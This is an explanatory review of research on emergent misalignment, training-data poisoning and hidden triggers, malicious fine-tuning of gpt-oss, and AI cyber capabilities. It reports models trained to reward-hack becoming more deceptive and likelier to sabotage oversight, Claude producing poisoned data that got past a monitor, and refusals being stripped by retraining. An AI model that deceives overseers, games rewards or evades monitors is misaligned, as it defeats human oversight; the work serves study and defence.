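One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model learned to imitate in pre-training. Pre-training text includes the words of trolls, villains and sarcastic advisers as well as helpful people. Insecure code given without warning is the kind of answer a malicious character would give, and the easiest way for training to make such answers more likely may be to make that character more likely in all contexts. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for evidence of this in OpenAI's models by separating their internal activity into recognisable features. Training on tasks such as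 writing insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which was then active on questions unrelated to code. Other strong features involved sarcasm and satirical bad advice.

Several teams have reduced misalignment by steering features of this kind, which is better evidence that the features help cause it than finding them, which shows only a correlation. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites a related finding that models made misaligned with different datasets end up with much the same internal pattern.

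A model could in principle learn to write insecure code and behave normally otherwise. Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that training can produce this narrow solution if it includes a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Without the penalty, training favours the broadly misbehaving solution, which fits the training data better and holds up better when the researchers disturb the model. This complements the idea that the model adopts a character, by explaining why it does so everywhere instead of only in code.

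*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's existing safety training without teaching it anything new about being malicious. Consistent with this, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more after training on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60 between starting alignment and the change). But models with higher starting scores also have more room to decline, which could explain some of the correlation.

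The erosion theory doesn't easily explain the effect in models that had no safety training to lose. Betley and colleagues saw it in a base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but that evidence is hard to interpret because the test resembled the training. After fine-tuning, the base model answered every question with code, so they had to place their questions inside a small web program. The OpenAI team ran a cleaner test on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. It scored 7% on their misalignment measure before the experiment, because of a few narrow problems, and became highly misaligned after training on incorrect answers, much like the ordinary GPT-4o. Erosion may add to the effect in some models, but it can't be the whole cause.

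### The referees' doubts

One referee recommended that Nature publish the paper. Another, whose comments run to several pages, still had substantial reservations after the revision.

The second referee mainly objected that the finding wasn't new. Earlier research had found a single internal direction that controls refusals in many language models, so the referee wasn't surprised that a narrow dataset could remove refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues replied that their models hadn't lost their refusals. The comparison with models trained to comply supports their reply, and this objection seems the weakest of those raised.

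The referee's criticism of the measurement was stronger. Eight questions is a small sample, and on 48 further preregistered questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 3% of the time or less. In reply, the team added results for GPT-4.1, which had much higher rates on the same questions, and said they aimed to show that the effect exists, not to measure its exact size. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the 20% figure can't be treated as a property of insecure code in general.

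Betley and colleagues never agreed with the referee about the word "emergent", which the referee considered hype borrowed from the science of complex systems. They use it as other language-model researchers do, for behaviour that appears in larger models but not in smaller ones.

The objection most relevant to security teams was that nobody would fine-tune a product entirely on insecure code. A real dataset might accidentally contain a small share of bad examples, a case the paper didn't test. Betley and colleagues conceded that the risk is low when practitioners curate their data carefully, and cited the OpenAI team's finding that insecure code had to make up at least 75% of a mixed dataset to cause misalignment.

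Dubiński and colleagues have since tested such mixtures, and that threshold now looks misleading. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the coding tasks, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with only 20% of the data insecure.

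The ordinary conversations had hidden the misbehaviour without removing it. A model used mainly to read and write code will usually encounter the coding format, so the usual chat questions would test it only in the setting where it behaves well.

Adding the good data afterwards worked much better. When the team trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly disappeared. In the coding format, they fell to 0.41%, slightly above the untouched model's 0%.

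### Replications on other models

The effect is easy to reproduce in OpenAI's models of that period. Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers in roughly half of cases. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* repeated the GPT-4o experiment and found worse results on all six benchmarks it used. Deception rose most, by 23.1 percentage points.

Results for open-weight models are much less consistent. The same paper covers 12 of these models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion parameters, trained on both secure and insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became misaligned in both of two training runs, and three others did so in one. The two that did so in both runs are very large, which fits the claim that the effect grows with model size.

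The training data seems to matter at least as much as the model. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on subtly harmful security advice instead of insecure code. Betley and colleagues cite these 2025 results in their replies to the referees.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | About 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | Harmful security advice | 51% |
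| Qwen3-32B | Insecure code | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Harmful security advice | 14% |

Qwen3-32B became misaligned after training on bad advice but not on bad code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), which includes the newer Qwen3.5-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B, also found that different datasets of harmful advice have similar effects, which differ from those of insecure code. For a security team, wrong guidance in the training data, such as a manual that recommends an unsafe setting, may therefore be a greater risk than flawed programs. Some of the variation between these studies must also come from their different questions, judges and training settings.

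The experiments closest to real development involve reward hacking, where a model learns to cheat on a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The OpenAI team found that training a model to cheat on real coding tasks made it more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but didn't produce broad misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues recount that Anthropic did see wider misbehaviour after reward hacking in a realistic training process. Further safety training eliminated this misbehaviour in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of the model as an agent.

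Fine-tuning on other subjects can also affect the code a model writes. *SoK* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder on text that contained no code and found more vulnerabilities in the models' programs, though the programs worked as well as before. Hazardous text raised the number of vulnerabilities by 34%, more than twice the increase from benign text. This makes it more plausible that political training affected DeepSeek-R1's code, as CrowdStrike suggested, but it isn't evidence about R1.

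### Training data planted to cause harm

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which examples were bad, but a developer who collects data from the web, buys it or generates it with another model may not. Developers screen training data partly to catch harmful examples that someone may have planted on purpose.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested that defence at Anthropic. They asked Claude to produce training data that would get past a monitor much like Anthropic's production ones and still leave a small research model misaligned. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models and presents the work as a way to find gaps in its monitors before someone else does.

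The contest was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor it had to get past. An outsider normally couldn't, and Anthropic has other defences besides screening. The result shows that a dataset can pass a screen without being harmless, but it doesn't measure how often planted data would get through in practice.

Screening can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic records of an agent using tools. In tests where the model could leak information, it did so 4.6% of the time before fine-tuning and about 24% afterwards, and removing the harmful actions from the records made no meaningful difference. Fine-tuning on records that were benign from the start also raised the rate, to 15.5%. More than half of the increase therefore didn't depend on any harmful source, and filtering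 couldn't have prevented it.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can pick up another model's preferences, or its misalignment, from text the other model wrote, even when that text looks unrelated, such as lists of numbers. This happened only when both models came from the same base model. Many security datasets consist of text that another model wrote, so using a generator from a different base prevents this kind of transfer.

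In a joint study, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden behaviour in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. This gives developers reason to doubt that a large amount of clean data will cancel out a few planted examples. The researchers also argued that measuring planted data as a percentage of the whole is unrealistic, because training sets grow with the models.

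Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that adding clean data can make the problem worse. Their simplest demonstration used a harmless behaviour, answering in German. They instructed a model to answer only in German, gave it prompts that contained a particular name, and collected the lists of numbers it wrote in reply. Qwen3-8B never answered in German after training on these lists alone. When they added many clean lists, written without the German instruction or the name, it answered in German 72% of the time when a question contained the name and never otherwise.

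Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean examples help the model learn which cue the unusual behaviour goes with. Someone who always eats prawns with the same sauce and always falls ill can't tell which is to blame. If they then eat prawns without the sauce and stay well, the sauce is the likely cause. Similarly, the clean lists show that number lists don't go with German, which leaves the name as the likely cue. A simple statistical model reproduces the overall pattern, though the researchers treat it only as a hypothesis.

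They then tested Qwen3-8B for misalignment. It gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time before training and 6.7% after training on the harmful examples alone. When clean examples were mixed in, the rate was 15.7% with the cue and 4.5% under an ordinary prompt. A developer who tested a model trained only on the suspicious examples, or tested the finished model without the cue, would have found almost nothing wrong.

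In the mixtures of insecure code, the bad data was harmful alone and the good data hid the effect, whereas here the bad data did almost nothing until it was combined with good data. In both cases, the developer learns little from inspecting examples one at a time.

### Training a model on vulnerable code

These results don't mean that defenders should keep vulnerable code out of their training data, because most defensive datasets use it differently. In Betley and colleagues' dataset, the assistant presents flawed code as if it were a good answer. A model trained to detect flaws is instead given the vulnerable function in the question and says whether it is flawed, while SafeCoder's training made the model less likely to produce the flawed version of a program. These uses probably carry less risk because the model never practises deceiving the person who asked, but this is an inference, as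 none of the experiments above tested them.

If a model must be trained to produce vulnerable code, for instance to create exercises for students, the requests in the training data should state that purpose. Further training on ordinary helpful conversations should then remove most of any resulting misbehaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) proposes a more selective way of mixing in good data, which favours examples to which an aligned model assigns a high probability and a misaligned model a low one. Dubiński and colleagues caution that mixing in good data by any method may hide the misbehaviour instead of removing it.

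The more important step is to test the finished model, trained on the complete dataset, with questions unrelated to security. A team should ask them both plainly and in the formats used in training, including code templates and agent tasks, and compare the answers with those the model gave before training. A team that knows its own data can guess many of the relevant cues, but not one that someone else planted, so it also needs to know where its data came from. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that identify a source before combining datasets, since these could act as cues, but they haven't tested this.

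Much less is known about the strongest current models. The highest rates come from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has long since superseded, and the newer open models in these studies are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. Clarke and colleagues' language-model experiments used only two small models, nearly always with a method that trains a small set of added parameters, and didn't test pre-training or full fine-tuning of larger models. Anthropic's summary of the screening experiment likewise mentions only a small research model. The news story *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that the data also worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. If that is right, the problem isn't limited to small models, though an early version wouldn't have had all the training a released model gets.

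The data is also mostly artificial. Betley and colleagues used synthetic tasks in which every answer was flawed, and they note that most later studies also relied at least partly on machine-written examples. When the OpenAI team trained a model on incorrect human-written answers, it became broadly misaligned, but its answers also tended to become incoherent. In real projects, programmers introduce flaws by mistake, scattered among sound code and often fixed later. None of these experiments trained a model on such code and then looked for misbehaviour elsewhere.

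## Developer tests of an open model retrained for attack

The experiments so far mostly measured side effects of fine-tuning, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can also retrain it for attacks on purpose. The developer can't prevent this or withdraw the model, because the copy runs on someone else's computers. The developer therefore needs to estimate, before publishing a model, what a capable adversary could retrain it to do.

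In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI retrained gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models the company was about to release, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They call this malicious fine-tuning, and OpenAI has not released the resulting models. Developers of earlier open-weight models usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests, but the researchers point out that this rate describes only the released version, which a determined attacker can change.

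### The assumed adversary and the tests

Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect relevant data, and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. This adversary can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, so it has a reason to download gpt-oss. The team used OpenAI's internal training tools to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could achieve.

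OpenAI tested whether the retrained model would reach the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking capabilities that could cause severe harm. A model reaches this level if it significantly increases existing risks of such harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI is most concerned about advanced attackers using AI to remove bottlenecks and run more operations at once.

The team tested models' security skills with capture-the-flag challenges and five cyber ranges. The challenges were sorted into high-school, collegiate and professional levels, and a model got credit for a challenge if at least one of twelve attempts succeeded. The cyber ranges are emulated networks where a model has to chain several steps together to reach a goal. In one range, it has to move between the machines behind an online shop. OpenAI has no human scores for these tests but expects that a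 security professional could solve all five ranges and most of the challenges.

The only comparison model in cybersecurity was OpenAI's o3, then one of the company's most capable released models. OpenAI had already judged o3 well below High in this field. The results below come from the paper and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which reports the gap between the retrained model and o3.

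| Test | Original gpt-oss-120b | Retrained for cybersecurity | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collegiate challenges | Second to o3 | Not tested, because it had trained on them | Best |
| Professional challenges | Slightly below the retrained model, within the margin of error | 3 percentage points below o3 | Best |
| Cyber ranges, without help | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Wallace and colleagues warn that some of their margins of error are several points wide, especially in cybersecurity, so despite the three-point gap, the retrained model may be about as good as o3 at professional challenges. The paper describes it as below o3, while the model card describes the two as comparable. The conclusion about High holds either way, because o3 was also below that level and solved none of the ranges.

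The documents also differ on what happened when the models received a rough plan for each range. According to the model card, they still solved nothing, but the paper's wording suggests that hints helped in some cases.

### Refusals and skill

OpenAI also tested a copy trained only to stop refusing, which let it separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of adding skill. That copy refused almost no unsafe requests, and Wallace and colleagues found that this kind of training can leave scores on general tests intact. An adversary with these resources could therefore remove the model's trained refusals with little loss of skill.

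Most of the retrained model's improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from better use of a web browser. The original model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the retrained model beat the expert baseline of about 20%.

The original model never refused during the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals couldn't raise its score. Any improvement had to come from added skill, and the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Browsing didn't seem to help much either. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found information that helped it make progress in only 4%.

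Refusals could still matter in a real attack. A model that readily solves practice puzzles might refuse to break into a hospital's network. Removing that refusal would help an attacker, but these tests wouldn't measure that benefit.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gain in skill to gpt-oss's extensive earlier training as a general agent. Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools, guessed at answers, and gave up too soon on promising approaches. More practice at hacking puzzles wouldn't necessarily fix these problems.

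The training data may also have been too limited. Its 264 challenges covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software. The team acknowledges that further pre-training might add knowledge that its method could not. OpenAI has since trained GPT‑5.6 Sol to be better at developing exploits, so the company evidently expects security training to add skill to a stronger model.

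The tests could also have missed a gain. When every model scores zero on the ranges, the scores can't show whether retraining brought one of them closer to success. The study is good evidence that this retraining didn't produce a large gain in skill, but it can't rule out a gain of a few points.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can also keep trying until something works. Wallace and colleagues estimated how far this would take gpt-oss by fitting a simple formula to its scores:

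share of challenges solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how much a new attempt differs from earlier ones. If α is 1, the attempts are independent. If it is lower, the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so extra attempts help less. With a 10% chance per attempt, the model would solve about 72% of challenges in twelve attempts if α is 1, but only about 31% if α is 0.5.

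The fitted curve implied that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to solve 75% of the professional challenges. That might be practical for a well-funded group searching open-source code on its own computers. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention. The team calls the estimate naive, and it covers only puzzles, so it doesn't show how many attempts a real intrusion would take.

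### The decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b didn't reach High in either field, even after retraining. The company released the model in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the results contributed to that decision. The abstract of its ICLR 2026 version instead says the results led the team to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited.

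The case for limited new harm is less complete in cybersecurity than in biology. In biology, the team compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models that attackers could already download (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and found that at least one usually scored about as well as the original gpt-oss. They made no such comparison in cybersecurity, so we know that the retrained model did no better than o3, but not how much it added to what attackers could already do with other open models.

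### METR's review

Three outside parties reviewed the method before release: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and the researcher Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR published its own account in October 2025.

METR saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts of tests on a retrained version of o4-mini, a different OpenAI model. It also met with the researchers. OpenAI limited the review to recommendations about catastrophic risk that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

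METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Most concerned ways to get more capability out of the model or additional tests to run. In response, OpenAI:

- fixed a biology test that had overestimated performance, and reran the models on it
- added training data that more closely resembled that test
- stated its assumptions about the adversary's money, expertise and data
- reported more fully how refusals affected the results
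- showed how some scores changed with more computing or more attempts.

METR counts five of its urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. Its summary lists eight of the 17 recommendations as implemented, but METR reports that OpenAI counted nine. The partly addressed recommendation may explain the difference.

That recommendation was to publish clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement and later said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't share those thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check the scores but can't check whether OpenAI applied its standard consistently.

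METR also wasn't asked about actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model for its own purposes and then releases the result for others to build on. A security company could do the same. Cisco and Trend Micro already retrain open models for defensive work, though on a much smaller scale than in METR's example.

METR did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change its conclusions, but it removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. The review bears more on biology than on cybersecurity, since several of the urgent recommendations concerned a single biology test and none was specific to cybersecurity.

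### How well the reasoning holds up

A comparison with o3 was useful in August 2025 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be well below High. The finding about gpt-oss still stands, but the same kind of comparison is little help in judging the risk from newer models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since the institute began testing, which came with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A developer who approved an open model today because it was less capable than the best closed one could be releasing something far more capable than o3.

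Comparing each release with existing open models has a different weakness. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a series of small improvements could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release seeming significant. They recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, so it matters that OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds.

Attackers' tools can also improve after a model is released. This is a particular concern for gpt-oss because better software around the model might prevent some of its failures, such as losing track of time or abandoning a good approach. OpenAI tried a few other ways to get more from the model, and none added more than four points. But it used fairly simple software, and it describes the scores as lower bounds in its model card. Srsly Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reports that vulnerability researchers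 are getting better at finding bugs with open-weight models, even ones that trail the frontier. The 2025 result is therefore weaker evidence about what someone could do with the same weights several years later.

OpenAI also chose the tests, the assumed adversary and the threshold, then decided whether the results were good enough for it to release a model it had already built. METR could suggest better measurements but had no say in that decision.

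Even so, the method is clearly better than reporting refusals alone. OpenAI found that it could reduce refusals to almost zero, so a high refusal rate at release would have been little evidence about the worst case. A weak result from a team with OpenAI's tools and experience is also more informative than the same result from a small outside group, which might have trained the model badly. And because the weights are public, other researchers can retrain gpt-oss and check the conclusion, which they can't do with a closed model.

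The developer is also the only party certain to have the model while the release can still be cancelled. AISI notes that publishing the weights of a highly cyber-capable model creates an irreversible risk. Leaving the test to outsiders would solve the conflict of interest only if they got full access before publication and enough time to run the test.

The decision looks reasonable for gpt-oss itself, based on the cybersecurity evidence. The model's failure on ranges that a professional should be able to solve is a strong sign that it lacked important skills, even though success at practice puzzles wouldn't have proved that it was dangerous. A model that solved some of those ranges before retraining would need harder tests and a much larger effort to find its limits.

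### Open models released in 2026

Several newer open models are strong enough to need that kind of test. *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026) reports that the company's open-weight model Ergo passed 65.4% of tasks on an internal software engineering test, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5. Software engineering differs from hacking, but the result is relevant because general weaknesses as an agent held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's security tests, and Amazon built Ergo to carry out long tasks on its own.

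Amazon's announcement compares Ergo with other models on twelve benchmarks, none of them specifically about security. It also promotes the freedom to customise the model with a customer's own data, which an attacker would use too. The announcement doesn't mention a retraining test, but companies don't normally report those in product announcements, so Amazon may still have run one. It is also unclear whether the developers of Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro published anything comparable to OpenAI's study.

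The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that outside evaluators placed GLM-5.2, a recent open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, only a few months behind the leading closed models in capability but far behind in safety. Such evaluations can warn defenders about a model that is already in circulation, but by then the developer can no longer keep the weights private.

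## Comparisons of released models with and without cyber training

A developer can try to limit its models' attack skill by leaving security tasks out of their training or by removing what they have learned. Anthropic says it left such tasks out of two models released in 2026. It also built stronger models that year and ran much the same tests on all of them, so the scores give some idea of how much attack skill comes with ordinary coding skill.

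### Anthropic's account of its training

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, largely because of its skill at developing exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says the company didn't explicitly train the model to develop exploits. It attributes the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and says the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

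Mythos Preview produced working exploits far more often than the older Claude Opus 4.6. It turned known flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits 181 times, while Opus 4.6 did so twice in several hundred attempts. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported 157 successes on ExploitGym for Mythos Preview and 15 for Opus 4.6.

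Claude Opus 4.7 came out about a week after Mythos Preview. During training, Anthropic "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them while keeping its other skills. In its announcement, the company didn't describe the method or report whether it worked.

Some test scores suggest that the experiment reduced Opus 4.7's attack skill, but any reduction was uneven. Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, but no better at reproducing known flaws on CyberGym. Anthropic reports a score of 73.1% for Opus 4.7, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) uses 74% for Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 also did worse on ExploitGym, though partly because it gave up early, as the first section noted. But when Cheng and colleagues tested models on flawed smart contracts (programs that manage cryptocurrency),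 Opus 4.7 exploited one that no other model except Mythos Preview had managed to exploit.

Anthropic describes a simpler policy for the next two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July, the company says it intentionally avoided training both on cyber tasks. Opus 5's system card uses weaker wording, saying that Anthropic "did not deliberately train" the model on them, which would allow for some security work among its ordinary coding exercises. Neither statement rules out security material in pre-training, and Opus 5 learned from public web pages, which include many vulnerability reports and security manuals. A model "without cyber training" has therefore had no deliberate practice at security tasks but can still know about the subject.

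### Opus 5 and Mythos 5

When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic's strongest model at cyber tasks was Claude Mythos 5, which it had released to a small group of partners in June 2026. In the July announcement, Anthropic described Opus 5 as close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially behind at exploiting them. The figures for this comparison come from the system cards.

In the Firefox 147 evaluation, a model starts from known crashes in the browser's JavaScript engine and has 250 attempts to turn them into full exploits, with partial credit for gaining some control over the processor. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, simulates multi-stage attacks on networks with defensive monitoring. Anthropic turned off its safeguards for all the results below, so these results show what the models could do without the restrictions customers face.

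| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 as a share of Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with at least partial control | 172 | 218 | 225 | 97% |
| Firefox 147, full exploits | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
| ExploitBench, average steps reached out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 94% |
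| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found a flaw in nearly as many targets as Mythos 5 (less than 1% fewer) but produced 69% fewer full exploits. The gap in full exploits varied by test and was as small as 25%.

In a June system card, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.8 had scored on 61.5% of OSS-Fuzz targets. That is actually the share on which it failed, according to the system cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The error makes Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 look about half as large as it was.

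The OSS-Fuzz exploit counts are also too small to be strong evidence on their own. If each of the 17 exploits were equally likely to have come from either model, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen about one time in twenty. The Firefox result, 131 against 221, is much stronger evidence of a real difference, although the attempts draw on only 50 categories of crash.

In the Firefox test, Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 on the early steps of exploitation but falls behind near the end. Of the attempts that reached at least partial control, Mythos 5 turned 98% into a full exploit, Opus 5 60%, and Opus 4.8 13%. ExploitBench has the same pattern, with a small gap in the average number of steps and a larger one in finished exploits. Anthropic reads the Firefox scores as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, but the test supplies the crashes, so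 partial control is an early step in exploiting a flaw, not in finding one.

The near-tie in finding flaws may be partly due to a ceiling on scores. Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 all scored between 76% and 80%, as would be expected if most of the remaining targets were out of reach for any current model. Epoch AI noted in June that no public benchmark for finding flaws in source code was still hard enough to separate the best models. A harder test than OSS-Fuzz might reveal a gap.

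Anthropic also ran ExploitGym and found that Opus 5 approached Mythos 5 when each task had a two-hour limit. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 fell behind when the limit was six hours. This comparison also has a weakness, because each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

### What else could explain the gap

Mythos 5's lead in exploits can't be confidently attributed to cyber training, because Anthropic hasn't said that the model had any. Its general description of the training data lists public web text, other datasets and synthetic data, but doesn't mention cyber tasks. Anthropic denied explicitly training Mythos Preview on such tasks, so both models in the comparison may have lacked cyber training.

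The models also differ in ways outsiders can't measure. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Opus 5 as undisclosed. Anthropic charges half as much for Opus 5 as for Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which suggests a smaller model but doesn't prove it. Both models trained on text that other models generated. If a model with strong security skills wrote some of that text, Opus 5 could have picked up part of those skills without attempting a security task.

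A general lack of ability doesn't obviously explain the gap. Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, a set of difficult software engineering tasks, and Anthropic calls it the best available on several tests of coding and knowledge work. One would expect withholding practice at exploits to produce a model that leads at ordinary coding but trails at exploits. This is the best argument that the training choice mattered, though coding benchmarks may not test the close reasoning about memory that many exploits need.

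However, even a small general difference between the models could produce the observed pattern, because an exploit is a chain of steps. If an exploit takes ten steps and one failure ruins it, a model that completes each step 99% of the time finishes about 90% of exploits, while one that completes each step 95% of the time finishes about 60%. The second model is 4% worse at each step but finishes 34% fewer exploits. Real steps aren't equally hard or independent, but the example shows how two models that look almost equal on everything else can differ widely in how many exploits they finish.

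Comparing Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 is more informative, since Anthropic says it kept cyber tasks out of the training of both. Opus 5 found flaws in twice as large a share of OSS-Fuzz targets as Opus 4.8. It produced 131 full exploits on Firefox, up from 22, and 99 on ExploitBench, up from 2. If Anthropic's account is accurate, most of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 on ExploitBench can be achieved without deliberate cyber training.

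Opus 5 caught up with Mythos Preview on that test. It averaged 10.14 steps in July, compared with 9.90 for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in April. Opus 5 remained behind Mythos Preview in finished exploits on Firefox and OSS-Fuzz. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it ran.

Anthropic's system card reports that AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on attacks against three simulated networks and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. It took over one company network from start to finish in eight of ten attempts. On a similar network with basic defences, which no model has fully solved, its best attempt got one step further than any earlier model had, but it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models.

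These weakly defended networks contain outdated software, reused passwords and configuration errors, and no one responds to attacks. An attacker needs patience and organisation, which a general coding agent already has, more than the ability to write a new exploit. Leaving cyber tasks out of training seems to have done very little to limit a model's ability to attack such networks. CyScenarioBench is a partial exception, as Opus 5 completed 72% as many challenges there as Mythos 5.

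### Whether direct training explains Mythos

Some people, including the AI researcher Beren Millidge, doubt Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. Millidge suspects that most of the model's jump in cyber ability came from reinforcement learning on attacks and defences that Anthropic had added to its standard post-training. Millidge calls this argument highly speculative and claims no inside information.

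Millidge argues that such training would have been easy to add, because a program can check whether an attack worked, and Anthropic already had systems for training coding agents and tests of attack skill built for safety reviews. The gains were also uneven: enormous in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller elsewhere. Millidge thinks an unusually large gain in one skill usually comes from targeted training, while larger models trained on more data tend to improve modestly at everything.

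The claim that a developer can train a model directly to develop exploits is convincing, because OpenAI has done so, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic did.

The pattern of gains is limited evidence of targeted training. Some of the smaller gains were on tests with little room left for improvement. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos Preview scored 94.5% on graduate-level science questions, while the next-best model scored 94.3%. On a harder exam covering many subjects, Mythos Preview led by more than 11 points, and on a test of searching very long documents it scored 80% against 38.7% for Opus 4.6. Millidge suspects targeted training there too, but a model that improves sharply on several tests at once could also just be much better overall.

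Opus 5 is a more direct counterexample. It produced about fifty times as many exploits on ExploitBench as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says it had no cyber training. That increase is as sharp as the one Millidge set out to explain. Modest improvements at each step of an exploit could produce it. If an exploit takes ten steps, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises the rate of finished exploits from about 11% to 60%. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's claims about either Mythos Preview or Opus 5, and someone who distrusts the first may also distrust the second.

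Epoch AI reviewed public evidence on the size of the Mythos jump by combining about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of exploit development, into an index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The wide interval for Mythos Preview is consistent with anything from a strong but ordinary release to a break from the earlier trend, but Epoch AI considers it clear that exploit development improved substantially.

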